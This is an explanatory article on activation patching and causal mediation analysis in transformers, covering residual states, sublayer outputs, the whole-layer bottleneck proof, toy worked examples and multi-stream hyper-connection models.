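# Residual-Stream Layers and Sublayer Outputs as Causal Mediators in Transformers

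## Layers, sublayers and causal mediation

A transformer language model computes a series of intermediate vectors to predict the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour in terms of these vectors. Much of their work consists of interventions, in which they overwrite one vector, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the output changes. A causal mediator is an internal variable through which a change in the input changes the output. Before intervening, researchers have to decide what counts as one variable, which could be a single number inside a vector, the output of one attention head, a direction in a vector space, or the state of the model after a whole layer.

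Whole layers, and the outputs of the two sublayers inside each layer, are the largest units commonly used as causal mediators. A model has few enough of them that testing them all is feasible, but each carries many kinds of information, so a positive result can be hard to interpret. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from units this large. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly unfavourable assessment in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey in *Computational Linguistics*. Judging that assessment requires the transformer's equations and the definitions behind "causal effect".

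### From tokens to a next-token distribution

A decoder-only transformer, the architecture of the GPT models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the computation in a notation that suits intervention experiments well. The model first gives each position $i$ a starting vector, the sum of an embedding of the token and an encoding of its position:

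$$h_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i)$$

Each layer $l$ then adds two vectors to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and $m$ the output of its MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network). No term in the equation deletes anything. If a later sublayer is to remove what an earlier one wrote, it has to add the negative. Applying the equation to all $L$ layers gives

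$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} \right)$$

This running sum is the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. In this account, the stream does no computing of its own and is a channel that carries information from sublayers to later ones. A residual state is the vector in the stream at one position after one layer.

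The two sublayers differ in what they read. Attention at position $i$ reads the residual states of that position and all earlier ones, $h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}$, and never those of later tokens. The MLP reads only its own position, in the state $u = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}$ that attention has just updated:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma\big( W_{\text{in}}\, \gamma(u) \big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the current state, $W_{\text{in}}$ maps it to a hidden layer of neurons, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets how strongly each neuron activates, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Each layer has its own $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. Both sublayers write only to their own position, so attention is the only route between positions. If an MLP retrieves something about the Eiffel Tower at the token "Tower", that information can affect the prediction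 at the end of the sentence only after an attention sublayer has moved it there.

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector, $h_T^{(L)}$, into one score per vocabulary item, called a logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Some models don't fit these equations exactly. Some GPT variants run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP reads $h^{(l-1)}$ without its own layer's attention output. Models with hyper-connections depart further because they keep several residual streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) patches such a model stream by stream.

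### Where researchers intervene

The equations for one layer contain three residual states: $h^{(l-1)}$ before the sublayers, $h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)}$ between them, and $h^{(l)}$ after both. They also contain the two sublayer outputs, $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$. Each of these has a separate value at every token position, so an intervention must specify a layer, a site and a position (or a set of positions). A parallel model has no residual state between the sublayers, because no component takes $h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)}$ as input.

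Overwriting a residual state replaces the whole sum of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs at that position, while overwriting a sublayer output replaces only one term of that sum. If a run would have produced the attention output $a_*$ and a researcher substitutes $a$, the stream shifts by $a - a_*$. The other terms already in the stream stay the same, but later sublayers take the changed state as input, so their outputs can change. Papers often plot the results of these two interventions side by side, even though they are quite different operations.

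### Total, indirect and direct effects

The vocabulary for measuring such interventions comes from medicine and the social sciences. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. A clinical trial measures the total effect of the drug, but someone may want to know how much of it runs through the aspirin. Robins and Greenland offered an analysis that works for nonlinear relationships in 1992. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, supplied the definitions that interpretability researchers now cite. Let $Y_x$ be the outcome with the treatment and $Y_{x^*}$ the outcome without it. Let $Z_x$ and $Z_{x^*}$ be the aspirin intake in each condition. Then, for one patient:

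- total effect: $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$
- natural indirect effect: $Y_{x^*, Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$, which is the change from withholding the drug but giving the patient as much aspirin as the drug would have led to
- natural direct effect: $Y_{x, Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$, which is the change from giving the drug but keeping aspirin at its untreated level

In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in a nonlinear system they need not. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated with a drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. Assume also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. The indirect effect is then zero because aspirin without the drug brings no recovery, and the direct effect is zero because the drug without aspirin brings none either. Yet the drug, taken normally, cures the patient, so the total effect is not zero.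 Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of going from $x^*$ to $x$ equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Since transformers are nonlinear, an indirect effect of 30% of the total does not imply that the other 70% went through other paths.

These quantities are hard to obtain with human subjects because, as Robins and Greenland pointed out, one would have to test the same people both with and without the treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this framework to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They observe that with a model, however, one can produce the output for the same sentence under any intervention.

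Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model put about 3.1% on "he" and 22.4% on "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. For the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set only the mediator to the value it takes with "man". They name a full layer as one possible mediator, but their experiments used neurons and attention heads. In the experiment closest to a layer-level test, they intervened on all the attention heads in a layer of GPT-2 small at once, and the effects were concentrated in the middle layers.

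The researchers were surprised that the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) later offered an explanation for the attention-head experiments: the two prompts differed by a single pronoun, and the upper bound on the nonlinear part of the effect shrinks as the two runs become more similar. If that is right, the near-exact sum depended a good deal on the choice of prompts.

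The direct effect in mediation analysis has little in common with the direct contribution of a sublayer output, which interpretability researchers also measure. The direct effect is the part of the input's influence that bypasses the mediator. The direct contribution is what the sublayer output adds to an answer's score without passing through later sublayers.

### One patched run

Activation patching is the technique that carries these definitions over to a transformer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with a short factual prompt and three runs:

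1. Clean run. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher stores the internal vectors.
2. Corrupted run. The model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. Patched run. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen site (say, the residual state at the last token of the landmark's name after layer 15) the researcher overwrites the vector with the one from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

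The replacement landmark must have the same number of tokens as the original so that the positions in the two runs correspond.

The measure that Meng and colleagues use is the probability of the clean answer $o$. Writing $\mathbb{P}$ for the clean run and $\mathbb{P}_*$ for the corrupted one, they define

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

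The indirect effect, in other words, is the patched run minus the corrupted run. This is Pearl's natural indirect effect with the clean prompt as the treatment and the corrupted prompt as its absence. (Mueller and colleagues write it with the opposite sign convention, as the unaltered run minus the run with the intervention, which matters when comparing papers.)

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. They normalize the effect by dividing the change from the corrupted run to the patched run by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For example, if the difference were 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the normalized effect would be $(1+3)/(4+3)$, or about 0.57. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the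 clean performance.

A high value shows that the patched vector sufficed, in that context, to move the answer. A value near zero often means that the relevant information was somewhere else, but not always. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, draws that conclusion from an unchanged output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a counterexample in which a component C needs correct input from both A and B. Restoring only one of them does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) shows mathematically that, in idealised models with affine connections between sites, patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic functions when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five.

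Researchers can also run the clean prompt and insert a vector from the corrupted run. This is usually called noising, and putting clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising. Denoising tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the site is necessary for it. In the example of A, B and C, noising identifies all three components. If C instead required only one of A and B, noising either one alone would change nothing, and denoising would be the better tool.

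Vaidvanathan and colleagues put a formula to the gap. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output when the prompt is $a$ and the mediator $M$ has its value from prompt $a'$. With $a$ as the clean prompt and $a'$ as the corrupted one, the noising effect minus the denoising effect is

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

This interaction term vanishes when the later computation is affine over the range in question, but it can be large otherwise. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ in one word, the two methods' rankings of attention heads agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.996). The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task of predicting which of two people receives an object, where the prompts differ more. Terminology also varies across the literature. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow Robins and Greenland in calling the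 denoising quantity the *pure* indirect effect, and they reserve "natural indirect effect" for noising, whereas Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising one.

### What to put in the mediator's place

So far the replacement value has come from a matched prompt. There are other options, and they answer different questions.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
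| Counterfactual patching | Inserts the vector from a matched prompt | Does this site carry the difference between these two prompts? |
| Added noise | Adds random noise to the embeddings of key tokens, then restores the clean vector at one site | Can this site bring back an answer that the noise destroyed? |
| Zero ablation | Sets the vector to zero | Does the output depend on this vector being there at all? |
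| Mean ablation | Inserts the average over a dataset | Does the output depend on how this vector departs from its average? |
| Resampling ablation | Inserts the vector from a randomly chosen prompt | Does the output survive unrelated information at this site? |

Counterfactual patching is the most precise of these, and the choice of prompt determines what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in vectors from the Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language, while vectors from "The Louvre is in" show where it processes the landmark. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows where the model selects which attribute to recall. The method cannot detect anything the two prompts share. For example, comparing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden will reveal components that distinguish the two politicians,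 but not components that only encode that the answer should be a country.

Adding noise removes the need to find a matched prompt. Meng and colleagues used noise scaled to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. However, noisy embeddings may be unlike anything the model met in training. Zhang and Nanda found that sublayer results depend on whether the researcher adds noise or substitutes tokens. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching MLP outputs was two to five times higher with noise than with a substituted landmark. They have some evidence that noise breaks mechanisms it should leave alone, though they do not call the noise results illusory. One attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small normally helps by detecting a repeated name, but under noise it lost most of that behaviour and appeared to harm the model's performance. They recommend substituting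 tokens.

The three ablations need no matched prompt either. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since a vector's usual value may be far from zero. A mean is somewhat better motivated, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that no actual input produces the average vector, so a mean ablation does not strictly measure a natural indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues describe ablations in general as high in recall and low in precision. If a neuron detects the word "dog", ablating it may well make the model worse at choosing "is" over "are" after "dog", but we would learn almost nothing about grammar from this. The problem should be worse for a whole layer, which contains much more than one such detector.

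### Four criteria, three goals and a verdict

A large effect therefore doesn't by itself show that a mediator was a good choice. Mueller and colleagues propose four criteria for judging that choice. Sparsity means using as little of the model's computation as possible. Generality means covering the widest range of data. Selectivity means capturing the phenomenon of interest and as little else as possible. Faithfulness means staying true to what the original model does. The criteria conflict with each other, and any one alone is easy to satisfy. For example, treating the entire network as a single mediator covers everything the model does but doesn't explain how it does it.

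How much each criterion matters depends on the goal, and the survey distinguishes three goals. Someone explaining a behaviour wants to meet all four criteria and produce a result that people can understand. Understandability matters less to someone verifying a hypothesis about a mechanism, because they already have an interpretation. They need to check whether intervening on a specific part of the supposed mechanism changes the behaviour as the hypothesis predicts, which Mueller and colleagues call counterfactual faithfulness. For the third goal, localization and editing, it may be enough to know where an ability is located. If the purpose is to edit the model, the main tests are how well it performs after the edit and whether the edit has side effects.

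By these measures, full layers and sublayer outputs are easy to search but hard to interpret. There are few enough that even slow methods can cover all of them, and their breadth makes them highly general. But they are neither sparse nor selective. Knowing that a layer encodes a concept does not show how the layer encodes it, what later computations do with it, or how to change it without disturbing neighbouring concepts. Mueller and colleagues say that full layers are rarely used as mediators in mechanistic work because each is a bottleneck through which all the model's information must pass. They conclude that layers and sublayers will generally be too coarse to explain behaviour or verify a mechanism, and that researchers with those aims should use them to narrow the search for finer mediators. They think full layers may suffice for localization and editing.

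This position is plausible, but it rests on the nature of the units and on a reading of other people's studies. The survey does not measure all the mediator types against the four criteria on a common task. It says that researchers seldom measure selectivity, the criterion on which layers are supposed to do worst, and tend to assume that it will follow from faithfulness and sparsity. Both halves of the verdict therefore remain open to test. An intervention on a whole layer that predictably changed one behaviour and left others intact would count against the pessimistic half. The more generous half, about editing, would be weakened if the layers with the largest causal effects were no better to edit than the rest.

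## What patching the residual stream measures

The crudest way to test a layer is to overwrite its residual states at every token position at once. This is uninformative when the outcome is the next token, because every layer of a standard transformer then gets the same score, as a short proof shows.

### Why every layer scores the full total effect

Let $H^{(l)}(x) = (h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_T^{(l)})$ stand for all the residual states after layer $l$ when the model runs on prompt $x$. The two sublayers of layer $l+1$ take these states as their only input, and their weights don't depend on the prompt. The whole layer is therefore a fixed function $F_{l+1}$ with $H^{(l+1)} = F_{l+1}(H^{(l)})$. The last step, from the final position's state to the next-token probabilities $p(x)$, is another fixed function, $R$. Chaining them gives

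$$p(x) = R\big(F_L(\cdots F_{l+1}(H^{(l)}(x))\cdots)\big)$$

On the right-hand side, the prompt appears only inside $H^{(l)}(x)$. Now take a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x_*$ with the same number of tokens. Run the model on $x_*$, but replace all of $H^{(l)}(x_*)$ with $H^{(l)}(x)$. The remaining layers receive exactly what they would have received on the clean prompt, so they return $p(x)$. For the probability of the clean answer $o$,

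$$\mathrm{IE}^{(l)} = p(x)[o] - p(x_*)[o] = \mathrm{TE} \qquad \text{for every } l = 0, \dots, L$$

The same argument works for noising, with the two prompts swapped. Mueller and colleagues state this result in words, and it is what they mean when they call a full layer a causal bottleneck. The score follows from the architecture, so it would be 100% at every layer even in a model with random weights, as long as the two prompts led to different outputs. The experiment is useful for little besides checking code. If a whole-layer patch gives less than 100%, either the patching code has a bug or the model violates an assumption of the proof.

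### Where the proof stops

The proof covers one token. To see what happens after that token, we need more detail about attention. The reading position computes a query. Each position it can read has a key, which together with the query determines how much attention that position receives, and a value, which supplies the content. Models cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

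Suppose a researcher patches every position of the prompt after layer $l$ with states from another prompt, then lets the model generate an answer. Layers $l+1$ to $L$ compute their keys and values from the inserted states, but the cache for layers 1 to $l$ still holds keys and values from the original prompt. Attention in these lower layers reads them when the model processes its first generated token, so the second generated token can depend on both prompts.

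The extreme case is a patch after the last layer. If the states from "The Eiffel Tower is in" are inserted into a run on "The Colosseum is in", the next token is "Paris". But the whole cache still comes from the Colosseum prompt, so the model continues as it would after "The Colosseum is in Paris". A patch at the embeddings, by contrast, amounts to changing the prompt. Measures based on longer outputs can therefore distinguish whole layers, though part of the difference arises because earlier patches replace more of the cache.

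The proof fails for some recent models, even for the next token, because their later layers read something besides the residual states. The DeepSeek-V4 models (DeepSeek, 2026) use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and run only a few for each token. Most layers choose experts based on the residual state, but the first three choose most of theirs by a fixed function of the token's ID. After a whole-layer patch at layer 1, layers 2 and 3 would still pick those experts according to the original prompt's token IDs. Patches at layer 3 or later are unaffected.

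The exception is larger in the two smallest models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), E2B and E4B, which share keys and values between layers to save memory. Raschka, who writes explanations of model architectures, says that only the first 15 of E2B's 35 layers compute their own keys and values, and that the other 20 reuse those of an earlier layer. Patching all the residual states after layer 20 would change the queries in the remaining layers, but those layers would still attend to keys and values from the original prompt. Both models also add a vector to the residual stream at the end of every block, and Raschka explains that part of this vector comes from a table indexed by token ID. Restoring the bottleneck would also require replacing the shared keys and values and these extra vectors. In general, a set of internal vectors is a bottleneck only if every path from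 prompt to output passes through it.

### Patching one position at a time

To learn anything about location, researchers have to patch less than the whole layer, usually a single token position. Repeating the patch for every layer and position gives a grid of scores, usually shown as a heatmap. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing of facts made these heatmaps well known.

When two prompts differ in one token, the model's architecture determines much of the patching map before anyone runs the experiment. At the embeddings, all other positions hold identical vectors in both runs, so patching them has no effect and scores 0. Patching the changed token there is the same as changing the prompt, so it scores 100%. After the last layer, the model computes the next token from the final position alone, so that position scores 100% and every other position scores 0. Positions before the changed token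 score 0 at every layer, because attention does not carry information from later tokens to earlier ones.

Any transformer with a nonzero total effect will therefore give a map that starts at the changed token and ends at the final position, so the general pattern "the subject matters early and the last token matters late" is guaranteed. The experiment can reveal the depth at which the information moves between these positions, how abruptly it moves, and whether it passes through other positions on the way.

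The middle of the map is also easy to over-interpret. After layer $l$, the state at the subject position can influence the final position only through attention in layers $l+1$ to $L$, so its score measures how much relevant information those layers still move out of it. If the score falls from 100% after layer 9 to 0 after layer 10, the attention sublayer of layer 10 was the last to move relevant information out of the subject position.

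A clean residual-stream state taken after layer 9 already contains whatever layers 1 to 9 added at that position, so patching it in does not show where the model computed the information. The score would be the same if layer 2 or layer 8 had computed all of it, or if the embedding had contained it from the start. Heimersheim and Nanda write that in denoising, a component patched in layer $N$ "has seen clean versions of every component" in the layers before it.

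The scores in one layer also don't have to add up to 100%. If the subject's name spans two tokens and the model's answer depends on both, restoring either one alone may do nothing. Every single-position score for a layer could then be near zero, even though, by the bottleneck proof, the positions together carry the entire effect. A layer with no bright cells on the map may have its information spread over several positions.

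### A toy network

A network small enough to compute by hand makes these limits concrete. It has two positions, a subject and a final position, and the residual state at each is a single number. The subject starts at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The final position starts at 0 in both. There are three layers, each with one active sublayer:

- Layer 1's MLP adds twice the state at each position.
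- Layer 2's attention copies the subject's state to the final position, adding it to what is already there.
- Layer 3's MLP subtracts a third of the state at each position.

The output is the final position's state after layer 3. In the clean run, layer 1 raises the subject's state from 1 to 3, layer 2 adds that 3 to the final position, and layer 3 reduces the final position's state to 2. In the corrupted run every state is 0, so the total effect is 2. The table gives each clean state and the output that results from inserting it into the corrupted run.

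| Patch after | Clean subject state | Clean final state | Output, subject patched | Output, final position patched | Output, both patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 0 | 2 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (100%) |
| Layer 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (100%) |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 (0%) | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 (0%) | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |

The last column shows the bottleneck result, which is the same for every layer. The two columns before it form the layer-by-position map and show the copying in layer 2. Before the copying, patching the subject position gives 100% and patching the final position gives 0%; afterwards, the values are reversed.

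Layers 1 and 3 leave no trace. Layer 1 triples the subject's state, yet the score there is 100% both before and after. Suppose we delete both MLPs, leaving only the attention sublayer. The clean output is now 1 instead of 2, but every percentage in the table stays the same. A researcher with only the map could not tell a network that transforms its input twice from one that just copies it. (Patching the MLP outputs would distinguish them.)

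The toy model can also produce a gradual fade. This happens if layer 2's attention copies only half of the subject's state and an attention sublayer added to layer 3 copies the other half before the MLP acts. The clean output is still 2, but after layer 2, patching either the subject or the final position restores 1, so the map shows 50% at each. The fade occurs here because the final position reads the subject in two layers. The split is even because the toy model is linear, and it may not be even in a real transformer.

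### Reading a real map

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on small artificial tasks. In one task, the model receives an attribute and several entities, and must name the entity with the highest or lowest value for that attribute. In another, it must sort the entities. The researchers trained one version of each model to answer immediately and another to write out intermediate steps first.

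For the models that answered at once, the states at the query's tokens mattered mostly in layers 1 to 7 and faded after that. The map shows that the rest of the network had mostly finished reading the query tokens by then, but it doesn't show that the comparison happens in those layers. Pengmei and colleagues also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the answer from the state at the query's final token. The probes failed in the early layers, improved through the middle and did best near the output. This is consistent with the model gathering the information early and working out the answer later, although a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

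I'd trust the comparison map more than the sorting one.

With three entities that had not appeared in its composed training examples, the direct-answer model picked the right one 91% of the time but sorted them correctly only 18% of the time. The sorting map therefore had far fewer correct answers to explain.

When the models wrote out their steps first, the maps for both tasks showed no clear link between particular tokens and the answer, probably because the written steps repeat the relevant values and the answer can draw on several positions. Pengmei and colleagues insert corrupted states into a clean run, and corrupting one copy of a value has little effect when another remains intact. On a third task, which required following a chain of two relations, the model that wrote out its steps did show a strong pattern in the middle and upper layers.

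### Models with several residual streams

Everything so far assumes one residual vector per position. Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed hyper-connections, which replace that vector with $n$ parallel vectors, or streams. Xie, Wei and colleagues (*mHC*, 2025) developed a more stable version called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. DeepSeek-V4 uses this version with four streams in released models of 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

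Stack the streams at one position into a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows. In DeepSeek's notation, sublayer $k$ updates it by

$$X_{k+1} = B_k X_k + C_k\, f_k(A_k X_k)$$

The row $A_k$ holds $n$ weights that combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width, which the sublayer $f_k$ takes as input. The column $C_k$ sets how much of the sublayer's output is added to each stream. The $n \times n$ matrix $B_k$ mixes the streams with each other. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the update reduces to the ordinary residual update.

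The original design does not limit $B_k$, so the product of many such matrices can grow very large. Xie and colleagues measured a peak amplification of about 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model. To prevent this, they make $B_k$ doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Mixing then replaces each stream with a weighted average of all the streams and leaves their mean unchanged.

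The bottleneck proof still holds if $H^{(l)}$ includes all the streams at all positions, but a single stream is no longer a bottleneck, even at the final position after the last layer. The layer-by-position map gains a third axis for the stream, so four streams require four times as many patches. The architecture still guarantees that the final position carries the whole effect after the last layer, but it doesn't determine how that effect is split among the streams.

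The model also computes $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C_k$ from the streams, so changing one stream can change how the model reads and mixes the others. A researcher can let these weights adjust, which combines the stream's direct effect and its effect through the weights in one score, or freeze them at their original values. But frozen weights carry information from the original prompt that bypasses the patch, so even replacing every stream at every position may not reproduce the other prompt's output.

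*Ablate and Rescue* (March 2026) tested a 781-million-parameter model with 36 layers and four streams. The model was trained on only about 3.18 billion tokens and passed a knowledge check on just 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. The researchers therefore dropped correct answers as a measure and used the KL divergence between the normal and altered next-token predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When the researchers patched single streams between matched prompts, streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 kept its influence into the middle layers.

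The main experiment froze the mixing weights, set two streams $i$ and $j$ to zero at one layer, and then restored stream $i$ alone. The score is the share of the damage that this repaired:

$$\text{Recovery}(+i,-j) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(+i,-j)}{\mathrm{KL}(-i,-j)}$$

The averages over layers were as follows.

| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
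|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% |

*Ablate and Rescue* describes streams 0 and 2 as redundant because restoring either one repairs most of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 hold similar representations, but restoring stream 3 recovers 15.86 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. It seems right that similar vectors can have unequal causal effects, but the gap is not unique to this pair. In all three pairings that include stream 1, restoring it recovers less than restoring the other stream, and the gap is wider with streams 0 and 2.

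The recovery percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. For small disturbances, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams each supply a different half of a signal. Removing both shifts the logits twice as far as removing one, so the divergence is about four times as large, and restoring either stream gives a recovery of about 75%, close to the reported figures for streams 0 and 2. This calculation is only a guide, because zeroing whole streams is not a small disturbance. Still, a high recovery score alone can't show whether two streams carry the same information or different parts of it.

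Stream 2 in one trained model has no particular relation to stream 2 in another. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that the streams start as identical copies and that relabelling them, along with their weights, leaves the computation unchanged. Even within a model, heavy mixing would make it meaningless to follow one stream through the layers. In the four-stream models they studied, though, mixing was substantial only early on and later stayed close to the identity matrix, so the labels remained roughly stable.

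They also found that one stream came to dominate. It supplied most of what the sublayers read, received most of what the sublayers wrote and held most of the interpretable features recovered. When they fixed the mixing matrices to the identity except in every sixth layer, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. In a model like this, patching the dominant stream should resemble patching an ordinary residual state. The model in *Ablate and Rescue* looks less dominated by one stream, since even its weakest stream repaired more than half the damage on average.

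Other results suggest the pattern depends on how the model was trained. Alimaskina and colleagues reduced the dominance by giving the streams slightly different starting values. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) found near-identity mixing in some layers and mixing across all streams in others. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives, which might make a single stream a more selective mediator than an ordinary residual state. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model is about 360 times the size of the one in *Ablate and Rescue*, so the work could well be split differently among its streams.

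## What patching an attention or MLP output measures

Patching an attention or MLP output replaces one of the many additions that make up the residual state. This is better suited to finding where a model computes something than patching the whole state, which cannot show which layer was responsible. But the measured effect of patching a sublayer output still includes the responses of all later sublayers.

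### The first-order relation

Let $M$ be the output measure, such as a logit difference, and let $v$ be the vector at the site to patch. Write $\Delta v$ for its clean value minus its corrupted value $v_*$. If $M$ is roughly linear over this range, the effect of the patch is

$$M(v_* + \Delta v) - M(v_*) \approx \nabla_v M \cdot \Delta v$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. The gradient gives the change in $M$ per unit change in each entry of $v$, once all later sublayers have responded. To first order, then, a site scores high only if its contents differ between the two runs and the later computation is sensitive to that difference. An MLP that writes the same large vector in both runs scores zero.

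Because the residual stream is a sum, the difference in a residual state is exactly the sum of the differences so far:

$$\Delta h_i^{(l)} = \Delta h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( \Delta a_i^{(k)} + \Delta m_i^{(k)} \right)$$

Let $g_i^{(l)}$ be the gradient at $h_i^{(l)}$. Multiplying through by it splits the first-order effect of a residual patch into one term per earlier addition:

$$g_i^{(l)} \cdot \Delta h_i^{(l)} = g_i^{(l)} \cdot \Delta h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( g_i^{(l)} \cdot \Delta a_i^{(k)} + g_i^{(l)} \cdot \Delta m_i^{(k)} \right)$$

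Patching the sublayers one at a time does not measure most of these terms. Restoring the MLP output of an earlier layer $k$ has the first-order effect $g_i^{(k)} \cdot \Delta m_i^{(k)}$, which uses the gradient at layer $k$ instead of layer $l$. The layer-$k$ gradient also includes the responses of every sublayer between the two. The patch's first-order effect is guaranteed to equal the term only for $m_i^{(l)}$, the last addition before the state.

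### The toy network again

The toy network from the previous section is linear, so the first-order relation is exact there. Its total effect is 2.

| Restored output | Clean minus corrupted | Gradient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 MLP, subject position | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 (67%) |
| Layer 2 attention, final position | 3 | 2/3 | 2 (100%) |
| Layer 3 MLP, final position | −1 | 1 | −1 (−50%) |
| Sum | | | 7/3 (117%) |

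Restoring layer 1's MLP output raises the subject's state from 0 to 2. Layer 2's attention copies the 2 to the final position, and layer 3 subtracts a third of it, which leaves 4/3. Restoring layer 2's attention output puts 3 at the final position, and layer 3 reduces it to 2. Restoring layer 3's MLP output subtracts 1 from a state of 0, which leaves −1.

The map of residual states gave 100% both before and after layer 1, so it lacked this information. The subject's state after layer 1 differs by 3 between the runs, with 1 coming from the starting value and 2 from the MLP. With a gradient of 2/3, the starting value contributes 2/3 to the effect of patching that state, and the MLP contributes 4/3. These contributions are one-third and two-thirds of the effect, but the shares apply only to patching that one state.

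The three effects in the table add up to 117% because the sublayers act in series, so an effect can't be read as a sublayer's share of the total. Layer 1's signal reaches the output only through layer 2's attention, so the 100% for attention already includes it. That 100% also includes layer 3's subtraction, which the sum counts again. With a longer chain, the sum could be far larger. If ten sublayers in a row each passed on the entire signal, each would score 100% and the sum would be 1,000%.

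Nonlinearity is another source of mismatch. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that patching several components jointly introduces cross terms of the form $\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$, where $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the changes to two components and $H_{ij}$ captures how the output's sensitivity to one depends on the other. Patching one component at a time does not measure these terms.

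### Where the linear estimate fails

Researchers often compute the gradient estimate instead of running the patch, a method called attribution patching. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this estimate can miss an important component. One is saturated attention. If an attention head gives a token a weight of 0.01, raising that token's score by 4.6 would bring the weight to about 0.5. The linear estimate predicts less than 0.06 because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point.

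The other is cancellation. If a component adds 3 to the output directly and subtracts 2.9 through later sublayers, its true effect is 0.1. Overestimating the 2.9 by 3% would shrink the estimated effect to about 0.01, and the component would look irrelevant.

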